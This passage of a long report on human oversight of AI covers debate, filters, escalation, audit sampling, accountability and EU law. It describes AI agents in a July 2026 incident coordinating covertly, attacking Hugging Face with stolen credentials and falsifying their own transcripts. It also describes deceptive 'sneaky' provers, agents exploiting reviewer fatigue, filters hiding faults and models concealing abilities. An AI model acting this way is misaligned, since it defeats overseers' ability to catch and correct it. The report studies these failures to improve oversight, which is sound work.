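3. About half the participants also received six research questions from GPT-4. For one Lojban translation, these included the exact meaning of the word that GPT-4 had chosen for "cry".
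4. The participant revised their estimate, researched online for about 20 minutes without using AI, and gave a final estimate.

Participants were right 73% of the time with the research questions and 74% without them (p = 0.19). They would have scored 75% by accepting every answer GPT-4 gave. Ten other people who researched without AI help also averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 participants.

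The help may have been poor. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its research questions would lead a layperson in a useful direction. Among the first 67 participants, those who received research questions did slightly worse than those who didn't (72% compared with 74%, p = 0.027). This difference disappeared among the remaining 39 participants, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. But the researchers had also changed the instructions, so the bonus may not be the reason.

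Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after they did their research, even when the answer was wrong, although it rose less than when the answer was right. If they found nothing that contradicted the answer, many counted that as support for it. One who struggled with a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

Finding no contradiction should make someone a little more confident. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and 20 minutes of research would expose one wrong answer in five without ever casting doubt on a right one. A search that finds nothing then raises the probability to

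0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8) ≈ 79%.

Someone whose confidence rises to 95% is behaving as though the search would have exposed 84% of wrong answers.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. This is plausible, but people who misunderstand a legal rule might also become more confident in a wrong answer even if they never saw an AI's answer. Separating these explanations would require a larger group that researched the same questions without GPT-4's answers.

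A system that is usually right is also hard to improve on. Let p be its accuracy, c the share of its wrong answers that a person corrects, and f the share of its right answers that they mistakenly reject. On two-choice questions, the person's accuracy is

p + (1 − p)c − pf.

Suppose someone corrects 60% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. They would raise the accuracy of a system that is right 75% of the time to 82.5%, but lower the accuracy of one that is right 95% of the time to 88.5%. To improve on the second system, they would have to be more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one.

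Measuring only overall accuracy can therefore miss useful supervision. In a preliminary experiment, reported in the extended version of the study, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people discuss similar questions with GPT-3.5, whose direct answers were right 75% of the time. Participants were right 69% of the time, or 73% if they had first read an argument for each answer. The arguments didn't significantly improve accuracy overall, but they did when GPT-3.5's answer was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

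Good overall accuracy can also make supervision look better than it is. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who consulted a model did better than either the people or the model alone. But Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the general-knowledge questions and found that people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. They suspect that people answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't. Harder questions might also have led to longer conversations, so the message counts are only suggestive.

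### Solutions written to be checked

Another approach is to train the AI to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model only to get the right answers to school mathematics problems, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. Its solutions became hard to follow. People with 45 seconds to check each one made nearly twice as many errors as they did when checking less optimised solutions, according to OpenAI's *prover verifier games improve legibility*.

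They then tried prover-verifier training, in which a small model, the verifier, estimates whether a solution is correct. A larger model, the prover, earns reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its sneaky role. After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on a mixture that includes the latest solutions from both roles, so it learns to recognise new ways of making incorrect solutions convincing.

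In the ideal outcome, for every problem x,

v(x, h(x)) = 1, and v(x, s(x)) = 0 whenever s(x) is wrong.

Here h(x) is the helpful solution, s(x) is a solution from any prover of the same kind, and v is the verifier's score. The helpful prover must also always be correct. Kirchner and colleagues tried only to approximate this, and needed problems with known answers to train both models.

Over successive rounds, people became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful solutions. A small verifier can apparently stand in for a hurried human reader, at least on school mathematics. People also found the sneaky solutions harder to catch, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. A model trained this way would be dangerous if, after release, it used what it learned in the sneaky role.

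Training a model to write readable solutions also made it less accurate, which the researchers call a legibility tax. It got about 60% of the problems right, compared with 80% for the model trained only on correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided this by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original method. They used small, older models and no human readers, so it is still unknown whether people can check the rewritten solutions better. The rewriting model also has to keep the solver's answer even when that answer is wrong, so rewriting may make a mistake more convincing.

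### What an opponent adds

| Help | Who is rewarded for finding the opposing case? | What the judge reads | What happens if the helper is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Each debater | Both sides' arguments and quotations | The opponent can object before the verdict |
| List of faults | The critic | The answer and the list | Nobody defends the answer against invented faults |
| Evidence | Nobody | The answer and the sources | The judge can interpret the sources differently |
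| Research questions | Nobody | The answer, the questions and whatever the judge finds | The judge may look in the wrong places |
| Prover-verifier training | The sneaky prover, during training only | One solution | The solution may be clear, convincing and wrong |

Prover-verifier training requires the least reading from judges but gives them no objections to consider. A critic supplies objections and can point judges to a particular line, but judges who want to know what the critic missed still have to read the rest. Debate has the same limitation unless judges have good reason to think the opponent would have found any serious flaw.

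Showing evidence without a verdict has worked best with people when the AI is wrong, since it helped overall without making them follow the AI's mistakes. But in both experiments that tested opposing arguments, neither side replied to the other, so they provide little evidence about a full debate. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which any oversight method helped people more than reading a frontier model's preferred answer and its argument. Jain and colleagues' study comes close, since raters who saw only evidence did better than those who saw the AI's verdict and confidence (p = 0.043), though this was one of many comparisons.

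Adding an opponent may not be enough to overcome a judge's trust in the AI. Recchia and colleagues warn that judges who know, or can guess, which answer the system prefers may lean towards it before hearing any arguments. They suggest testing oversight methods on people who have already seen the system's answer.

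## What changes when an AI selects what the judge sees?

People who supervise AI often have far more material than they can read. They can use a filter, an AI that decides which cases or material the judge sees. Suppose the city official from the bridge debate now has 10,000 inspection reports to approve. A filter could choose which reports the official reads, show only a few passages from each, or replace each report with a summary.

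If the AI filters reports, the official never sees the ones it sets aside. If it selects passages, they are genuine, but the footnote that limits them may be missing. If it writes a summary, it can also introduce errors, because models can alter, omit or add information when they summarize, as *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) points out.

Debaters also choose which evidence the judge reads. But when Alice quoted the table of temperature ratings, Bob could quote the footnote she had left out. An ordinary filter has no opponent who can read the same material and benefits from showing the judge what was omitted.

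### A limit the judge cannot raise

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 reports contain a serious error. The filter passes on 500 reports, including 80 of the faulty ones, and the official catches 90% of the faulty reports they read. Overall detection is

0.80 × 0.90 = 72%.

Even if debates, juries or better training made the official perfect, detection would still be only 80%. A test of the official alone would show a 90% success rate because it would not count the 20 faulty reports the official never received.

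In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, an AI rated each sentence up to 50 times, and people took over when no more than 62% of its ratings agreed. The published figures imply that the AI was wrong about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, but only 111 of those errors were among the 280 sentences that went to people. The other 125 were in sentences where more of the AI's ratings agreed, so even perfect human raters would have raised overall accuracy to only 93.5%.

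### What the judge comes to expect

Only 1% of all the reports are faulty, but the filter raises that to 16% among those the official reads. This makes the official's rejections more likely to be correct. Suppose the official also wrongly rejects 5% of sound reports. If they read all 10,000, only 15% of their rejections would be correct, compared with 77% with the filter.

The change can also mislead the official. After months of rejecting about one report in six, they may conclude that the inspectors are careless. If they rely on the 1% figure instead, they may not check the selected reports closely enough.

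*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how the stated error rate affects a Claude model's checking of short financial briefs, each with either no errors or one planted wrong figure. The study assumed that a full check would take 27 minutes. At an error rate of 5%, skipping it would lose 30 minutes on average, so the two options were almost equally good, and the model checked every line in 54% of cases. Skipping the check would lose an average of 6 minutes at an error rate of 1% and 96 minutes at 16%, so a reviewer with the wrong rate in mind could easily make the wrong choice. The experiment doesn't show how people would behave, but telling them the error rate among the cases they actually see would take almost no effort.

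### How many cases should reach a person?

The filter could pass on more reports, which would raise the limit on detection, but the official might read each one less carefully. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this trade-off for escalation, where an AI passes a case to a person to decide.

The cases were 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as deleting files or deploying software. An AI gave each action a risk score, and actions at or above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a capacity of C reviews and then got worse. On review number ℓ, the chance of catching a dangerous action was

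r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 80% of dangerous actions at the 35th review and only 20% from the 65th onwards.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
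| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, sending everything to a person is less safe than letting the AI approve the actions it considers least risky. But when Turan ignored fatigue and treated a missed catastrophe as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy was to send almost everything to a person.

No people took part in the study. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and says the result follows from it. Real reviewers make mistakes even when they are fresh. Three AI personas standing in for human reviewers agreed only moderately about which actions were risky, and one called 87 actions safe while another called only 45 safe. A threshold that suits one reviewer may therefore not suit another.

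Fatigue may also matter less in some tasks. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) asked people to compare pairs of texts and found no clear drop in accuracy over a session. But many of those judgments took only seconds, so they are weak evidence about fatigue in someone reading their hundredth engineering report.

If fatigue works roughly as Turan assumes, an agent could exploit it by hiding one harmful action among many routine ones. A guard that escalates 88% of routine actions would send the reviewer 44 of the first 50. If the next action were harmful, it would get through 40% of the time. A guard that escalates 26% would send only 13, and the reviewer would still be fresh. The second guard would also fail after about 100 routine actions.

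### Searching the discarded reports

The official can find out what the filter misses by checking some of the 9,500 discarded reports at random. Twenty of them are faulty, so the chance that a sample of n reports contains none of the twenty is about

(1 − n/9,500)²⁰.

To bring this below 5%, the official has to check about 1,320 reports, more than two and a half times as many as the filter forwarded. If they miss a tenth of the faults in the reports they read, they have to check about 1,470.

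Even that gives only a rough idea of how good the filter is. A sample of 1,320 would contain about three faulty reports on average. Finding three would be consistent with roughly 5 to 60 faulty reports in the whole pile, so the filter could have caught between 57% and 94% of the faults.

The official could save work by starting with the discarded reports that the filter almost forwarded. If 15 of the 20 missed faults are among the 1,000 discarded reports with the highest risk scores, about 180 random checks there would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. But this leaves out faults in reports with low risk scores, and a filter that was deliberately hiding a fault would give that report a low score. The official therefore also has to check some of the other discarded reports.

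Another way to save work is to let an AI judge do most of the auditing while people label a sample to measure the judge's errors. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, worked out when this is a cheaper way to estimate the share of correct outputs than having people label a simple random sample. The condition is

(√A + √(D × c_L/c_H))² < θ(1 − θ),

where

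A = [θ√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − θ)√(α(1 − α))]² / (s − α)²

D = q(1 − q) / (s − α)².

Here θ is the share of outputs that are correct. The judge accepts a share s of the correct outputs, a share α of the wrong ones, and a share q of all outputs. One AI verdict costs c_L and one human label costs c_H. A reflects the uncertainty in measuring the judge's error rates, and D reflects the uncertainty from using a limited number of AI verdicts.

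The official's filter fails this test badly. If we count each discarded report as one the filter accepted, then θ = 0.99, s = 0.958 and α = 0.2, which makes A about 0.072, while θ(1 − θ) is 0.0099. Even if the AI verdicts were free, this method would need about seven times as many human labels as a simple random sample. The filter flags 4% of sound reports, and only 1% of all reports are faulty, so a small error in measuring the false alarms obscures the number of real faults.

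Few judges did well in the experiments either. Choi and colleagues tried 56 pairings in which one model judged another's answers to multiple-choice questions. Six pairings could save human labels on text questions, and none could on questions with images. Those six would save money only if a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, yet using it would have required four times as many human labels. These figures are optimistic because they leave out the cost of finding enough wrong answers to measure α.

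An AI's verdicts are more useful for deciding where people should look. Suppose the official checks random samples from both the 500 selected reports and the 9,500 discarded ones, then weights the results by the size of each pile. If about 30% of the checks go to the smaller pile, the official needs about 40% as many checks as with a simple random sample to estimate the number of faulty reports equally well. Choi and colleagues show that this kind of group sampling gives valid estimates even if the AI's confidence is badly calibrated, as long as the reports checked in each group are chosen at random.

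### 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found a way to send each other messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, describes the investigation that followed. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, a volume of text that Semafor compared to 10,000 novels.

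The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. It searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with records. AI agents also worked out when events happened, sorted messages and wrote up the findings. The investigators read the excerpts the agents picked out. The work used about $400,000 in API credits from OpenAI. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators had little time to read the results of three of the twelve searches.

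METR says the AI readers had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of them left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. The readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. For example, one attacker had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-looking description, and the AI reader didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader suggested that the first had overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the attack.

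METR also could not rule out that its AI readers were lying. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the two models involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR saw no sign of lying but was not confident it would have noticed. It says people could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

A separate problem was that the first selection of transcripts appeared incomplete. OpenAI had found about 285 by searching for signs of an intrusion. To test how complete they were, METR took 100 random messages from the agents' message board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and METR could find the author of only three in the transcripts. OpenAI later found six, and a larger sample suggested that the 285 transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

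OpenAI then ran a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had. This time METR could identify the likely author of 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages. The audit worked because the message board was a record independent of OpenAI's selection. Someone with only the selected transcripts could have read them all without error and still not discovered how much was missing.

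The missing material changed the account of what the agents had done. Ryan Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, says the team learned only on its third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, making it look as though they were running one command while they ran another. An earlier AI search for deception had missed this. A new search found it in 96 transcripts but missed at least one more that METR knows of.

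In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested AI readers on transcripts that people had already labelled. With false alarms on 5% of innocent transcripts, the best readers caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the cases in which a model had hidden its abilities. That 80% is close to what the official's filter achieves. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI readers can't yet be relied on to catch nearly every case but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The calculation with the official's filter suggests that even these estimates need care when misbehaviour is rare.

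### Extracts and explanations

Filtering what a judge sees within a case can also change the verdict. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check 15 AI answers about three articles on wildlife conservation. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw an AI's explanation of the answer.

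| What people saw | Seconds per correct judgment | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 84% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 98% | 60% |

The last two columns are estimates from the published averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was 86%, 83% and 81%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Most answers were right, so people lost little accuracy by accepting nearly everything, even though they missed more than half of the errors.

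The experiment probably makes explanations look worse than they need to be. Irons and colleagues instructed the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. The model's task was closer to consultancy than to honest summary, and participants might have been more sceptical if they had known that.

The paragraphs had the opposite effect and made people reject more right answers. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have rejected answers when the paragraphs did not contain enough to confirm them. The type of material made little difference for simple facts, such as where a study took place. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with the explanation.

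Summaries can also influence opinions on questions with no single right answer. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search results on debated issues. Those who saw an AI summary moved towards its position in both their attitudes and the policies they supported. The study did not test whether they became less accurate, but an official who reads only summaries could pick up a slant in the same way.

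Adding an AI to check the summary may not solve the problem of missing information. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that AI judges of clinical notes tend to overlook omissions. AI reviewers can also make the reverse mistake. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes 37 times they criticised a scientific paper for leaving out information it contained. It attributes these errors to the reviewers' limited memory for long material, which made them summarise what they had read and lose details.

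### Access to the source and a second filter

One safeguard is to let the judge read the original material. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a Claude model's analysis of 95 failed runs by AI agents. In 72% of them, evidence against the agent's mistake appeared in the transcript before the run failed, and usually no agent acted on it. A person who read only the agents' final account might never learn of that evidence.

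But people don't necessarily use the access they have. In 76% of the judgments in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, people had not expanded either text to read it in full. A link to the exact page makes checking easier. *EviSearch* (2026), a system that extracts data from clinical trials, attaches a page number and a quotation to every value it accepts. The quotation still shows only what the system selected, and an original record can also be wrong, as the falsified transcripts at OpenAI were.

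EviSearch also has two AI agents extract the data, and a person reviews the values they disagree about first. Without human review, the system was no more accurate than its better agent, but the disagreements helped show where the remaining errors were. If both agents make the same error, the person reviews that value later because the agents agree on it.

The official could instead give the 9,500 discarded reports to a second filter with the opposite incentive, rewarding it for every fault that a person confirms. Suppose it passes on another 500 reports, including 10 of the 20 missed faults. Detection rises from 72% to 81%, but the official has to read twice as many reports, and the second 500 lead to only 9 confirmed faults, compared with 72 from the first 500.

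The second filter would also need a penalty for false alarms, or it could earn more reward by flagging everything and exhausting the official. Opposed incentives might still not help much if both filters miss the same things.

Better filtering also means that the random audit has to cover more reports. With two filters, 10 faults remain among 9,000 unread reports, and the official would have to check about 2,330 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

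## Who answers for the decision when AI does most of the work?

Suppose the official with two filters approves all 10,000 inspection reports, and a bridge bearing later fails. The report on that bridge was faulty, but it was one of the 9,000 that nobody opened. The official signed the approval, but a manager decided how many reports the filters would forward, and a supplier built the filters. Blaming the official would be easy but would probably do little to prevent the next failure.

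A person who signs off on a decision is accountable for it only if they know the case well enough to explain the outcome, have the authority to refuse what the AI proposes, have the time to use that authority, and are liable to answer for the result. The official could have rejected any report and will have to answer for this one, but never had time to learn what was in it. An engineer who studied every report but couldn't hold up an approval would lack the authority. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds practical conditions. For example, training should include cases that the system got wrong, and employers who measure throughput must not penalise staff for overriding the system.

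### Four ways to divide the work

Suppose it takes a person 15 minutes to read a debate, or to check a case without one. This is how four arrangements would handle 10,000 cases:

| Who decides | Human time | Errors to expect | Can the responsible person explain a given decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides every case after a debate | 2,500 hours | The judge's own biases, and flaws the opposing debater missed | Yes, as far as the debate went |
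| A person decides 500 escalated cases | 125 hours | The same, plus every error the AI does not escalate | Only for the 500 |
| An AI judge decides and a person audits 200 verdicts | 50 hours | The AI judge's systematic errors, in every case they affect | Only for the 200 |
| People set the rules and AI applies them | Weeks to write the rules, then time for appeals | Bad rules, cases the rules did not foresee, and misapplied rules | The rule, but not always how the AI applied it |

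One official would need about a year and a half to decide every case. This official would know the cases best, but a debate covers only the points in dispute, and an applicant the official refuses would want to know more than that.

With escalation, the official knows nothing about most of the cases. Escalating the cases a judge feels unsure about helps only partly, since a quarter of the most confident verdicts in Carro and colleagues' 2026 study were wrong. Officials can also review some cases the AI didn't flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for food benefits in the United States. If reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors that the AI flagged, reviewing flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions to the target for payment errors. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised the number to 24. But nobody reviewed a flagged case twice,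 so any errors the reviewer failed to fix in those cases remained.

An AI judge can repeat a mistake whenever the same kind of case comes up, and a small audit may not reveal it. If an official checks 200 random verdicts and finds no errors, up to about 1.5% of all verdicts could still be wrong, or 150 in 10,000. The audit also has to include rejections, because checking only approvals would miss correct work that was wrongly rejected. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) covers 4,551 judgments by AI overseers on compliance tasks. When the overseers saw an elaborate account of how the work was done, they didn't miss more errors, but some confidently rejected correct work.

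Leaving AI to apply rules works best when the rules need little interpretation. If a benefit is open to anyone with savings below a fixed limit, an official can explain a refusal by pointing to the limit and the applicant's bank statement. If applicants must have made "a reasonable effort" to find work, the AI makes the real decision when it decides what is reasonable. The people who wrote the rule can defend it, but someone also has to be able to check how the AI applied it.

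### Do people catch the AI's mistakes?

A person who decides after reading AI-prepared material is a safeguard only if they notice when the material is wrong. Automation bias makes this hard even for experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

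The radiologists gave a different rating for almost one in five of the correct suggestions, so they weren't simply copying. A real product would probably be wrong less often than this simulated one. That would reduce the harm, but it would also give radiologists more reason to stop checking.

The way an employer sets up the work also affects how well people check an AI's output. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. When people had to correct the errors they flagged, they accepted more wrong figures. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably, and bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. Many real jobs also make it more work to reject a recommendation, since a reviewer can accept it with one click but must write a justification to reject it.

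Reviewers can also disagree with an AI often and still miss the errors they are there to catch. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. The professionals followed the advice 55% of the time whether or not the AI was biased, so their frequent rejections didn't single out the system that discriminated. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their decisions without eliminating it, according to the European Commission (2025), so some of the bias probably came from the professionals themselves.

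Judges often override algorithms. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, cites Stevenson and Doleac's 2024 study of sentencing, which found that age, marital status, employment and race predicted when judges departed from the algorithm's advice. But another study in the review found that some judges outperformed the algorithm, perhaps because they used information it didn't have. A high rate of overrides is therefore poor evidence of good oversight. An auditor would have to check whether judges overrode the recommendations that were wrong.

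Researchers know less about everyday oversight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments use artificial checking tasks. Participants may be less careful than a doctor treating a real patient, or more careful than a clerk doing routine work.

### A court case with one side missing

If a company sues someone over a debt and the person never responds, the court can rule for the company by default. Unlike in a debate, only one side turns up, but somebody still has to check the paperwork, including whether the person agreed to the debt and whether the company can prove it now owns the debt.

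*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that helps with these checks and cites documents but leaves the decision to a person. Reviewers' accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from roughly 88% to 94%, so they made a little over half as many errors. In one category of major errors, correct rejections rose by 33 points. Reviews took 24% to 34% less time, although the savings weren't statistically significant for proof of the agreement or of ownership.

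This arrangement gives reviewers most of what accountability requires. They can see the case, trace citations back to the documents, and refuse the request. Their time for each case is less secure, because a court could use the time saved to assign each reviewer a third to a half more cases. The citations also show only what the assistant found, and a default case has no opponent to point out what is missing.

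### Human oversight as cover

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that these policies rely on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If people can't, the policies may do harm. An agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who has the last word, and then blame that official when something goes wrong. Green would require agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that their plan for oversight works.

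That official could become what Elish (2019) calls a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology, even if they had little control over it. Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of an Air France airliner that crashed in 2009. In a later example, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company.

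The nearest human sometimes deserves part of the blame. Police concluded that the Uber driver had been streaming a television programme on a phone. But somebody else had decided that one person should watch a mostly reliable machine for hours, which people do badly.

Green's argument is strongest against oversight that nobody has tested. The default judgment study is the kind of evidence Green asks for, and the people in it did better with AI than without it. Removing the person wouldn't solve Elish's problem either. If an agency wrongly refuses an applicant, the applicant needs someone who can reverse the decision. The agency can also more easily treat the error as nobody's fault if no individual has to answer for it.

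It would be fairer to hold each party responsible for what it controls. Reviewers would answer for the cases they read. The manager who sets the caseload and the escalation threshold would answer for the cases that nobody had time to read, and the supplier would answer for a system that misses more than expected from its tests. In the bridge example, the manager would bear much of the responsibility.

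### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has special rules for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, such as assessing who is eligible for public benefits. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the rules on human oversight. Providers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities.

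Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for benefits systems and similar uses in August 2026, but the EU postponed it in July. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the new date as 2 December 2027.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* questions whether the provider of an AI system should have the duty to make people aware of automation bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the organisation that uses the system controls the caseload and working conditions. The Act requires that organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it sets no minimum time per case. It would also be hard to prove in court whether an overseer was aware of a bias.

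Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Even then, the person must have safeguards, such as the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

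An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the computer recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in December 2023 with *OQ v Land Hessen*, known as the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but kept the weighting of the data secret, and argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

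The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU ruled that a score with such "a determining role" is itself an automated decision. If the score were only a preparatory step, the applicant couldn't get an explanation, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to give one and the bank wouldn't have the information.

As Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, the score counted as a decision because of the factual finding that the banks relied heavily on it. The court set no percentage for heavy reliance. The professionals who followed AI advice 55% of the time would probably fall well short of "almost all cases", while an official who approves everything on the screen would not.

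The EU is now revising the GDPR. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, a Council draft appeared to drop a proposed change to Article 22. Member states agreed on their negotiating position in October (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*) and now have to negotiate with the European Parliament. The existing article applies until those talks produce a law.

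### Is a filter making decisions?

Article 22 protects people, so it doesn't cover a filter for bridge reports. But suppose 10,000 people apply for a hardship grant and a filter forwards 500 applications to an official. The other 9,500 people get refusal letters with the official's name at the bottom. Every application the filter holds back is refused, so the official relies on the filter even more heavily than the banks relied on SCHUFA's scores.

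If one authority runs the filter and sends the letters, the SCHUFA reasoning is hardly needed. No person considered the 9,500 applications, so the refusals are automated decisions whatever name is on them. The ruling matters more when an outside company runs the filter and only that company knows how it works. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency, not just the lender, has to comply with Article 22. By the same logic, the filter company might have to explain why it set an application aside.

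The argument is weaker if the filter picks out doubtful applications and the authority pays all the others, since few people would object to automatic approval. It is also less clear when a filter selects material within a case. An official who nearly always refuses when an AI summary recommends it is in much the same position as the bank, unlike one who reads a few selected passages and often decides either way, even though a missing passage may have changed the outcome. The ruling concerned only credit scores, so courts would have to decide how far it extends.

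The AI Act may cover more filters. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say that a system that sorts visa documents into fixed folders could be exempt from the high-risk rules, but not if it also filters out or hides documents, or labels some "less useful". A provider can't obtain an exemption just by adding a human reviewer, which addresses part of Green's complaint. The Commission would also treat several AI systems that jointly influence a decision as one system. Article 14 would therefore probably apply to the whole arrangement if debaters, an AI judge and a filter all worked on the same benefit claims.

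### The case for delegating more

Insisting on a human verdict has drawbacks too. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable over half a million people a year in the United States. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. On these cases, leaving the final answer to the physicians lost most of the improvement the model could have provided.

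A written case already contains the relevant facts, whereas a doctor has to get them from the patient, so the model's lead might be smaller in a clinic. Physicians may also learn to use AI better. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later trial in which GPT-4 did modestly improve physicians' performance, and other work suggesting that training helps. But models have improved a great deal since 2024, and overruling a model when it is right does more harm as models become more accurate.

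Human time is also scarce, and people suffer while they wait for a decision. Some may lose their home before even a careful decision can help them. An official who works 1,600 hours a year can read 6,400 fifteen-minute debates. If 10,000 grant applications arrive each year, 3,600 are still waiting at the end of the first year, and the last applicant in the queue will wait almost seven months. After two years, the wait is more than thirteen months.

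The strongest reason not to delegate everything to AI is that its errors can affect many people in the same way. A prejudiced AI judge could harm the same kind of applicant in every office that uses it, whereas a prejudiced official harms only the applicants whose cases they handle. Appeals may not correct this, because they help only people who know they have grounds to appeal.

An authority could delegate only the decisions that favour the applicant. If AI approved 8,000 clear applications, officials would need 500 hours to read debates about the other 2,000, and nobody would lose a grant without a person considering their case. Some wrong approvals would cost public money, but the authority could limit the loss with random audits. It would also have to include some good applications among those the officials review, so that they didn't come to expect a refusal every time.

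Courts could use AI after the judge has reached a view rather than before. A reader of Rozenberg's legal newsletter proposed this in response to a senior judge's warning about automation bias. The AI would check a draft judgment for overlooked authorities and inconsistencies, and the judge would remain responsible for the result. The Commission's draft guidelines are relatively favourable to tools that flag errors in finished human work, and the judge would at least form their first view without AI. But the judge would still have to do all the original work, so this would suit an appeal court better than a benefits office with a backlog.

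## Could debate justify trusting a system more capable than its judges?

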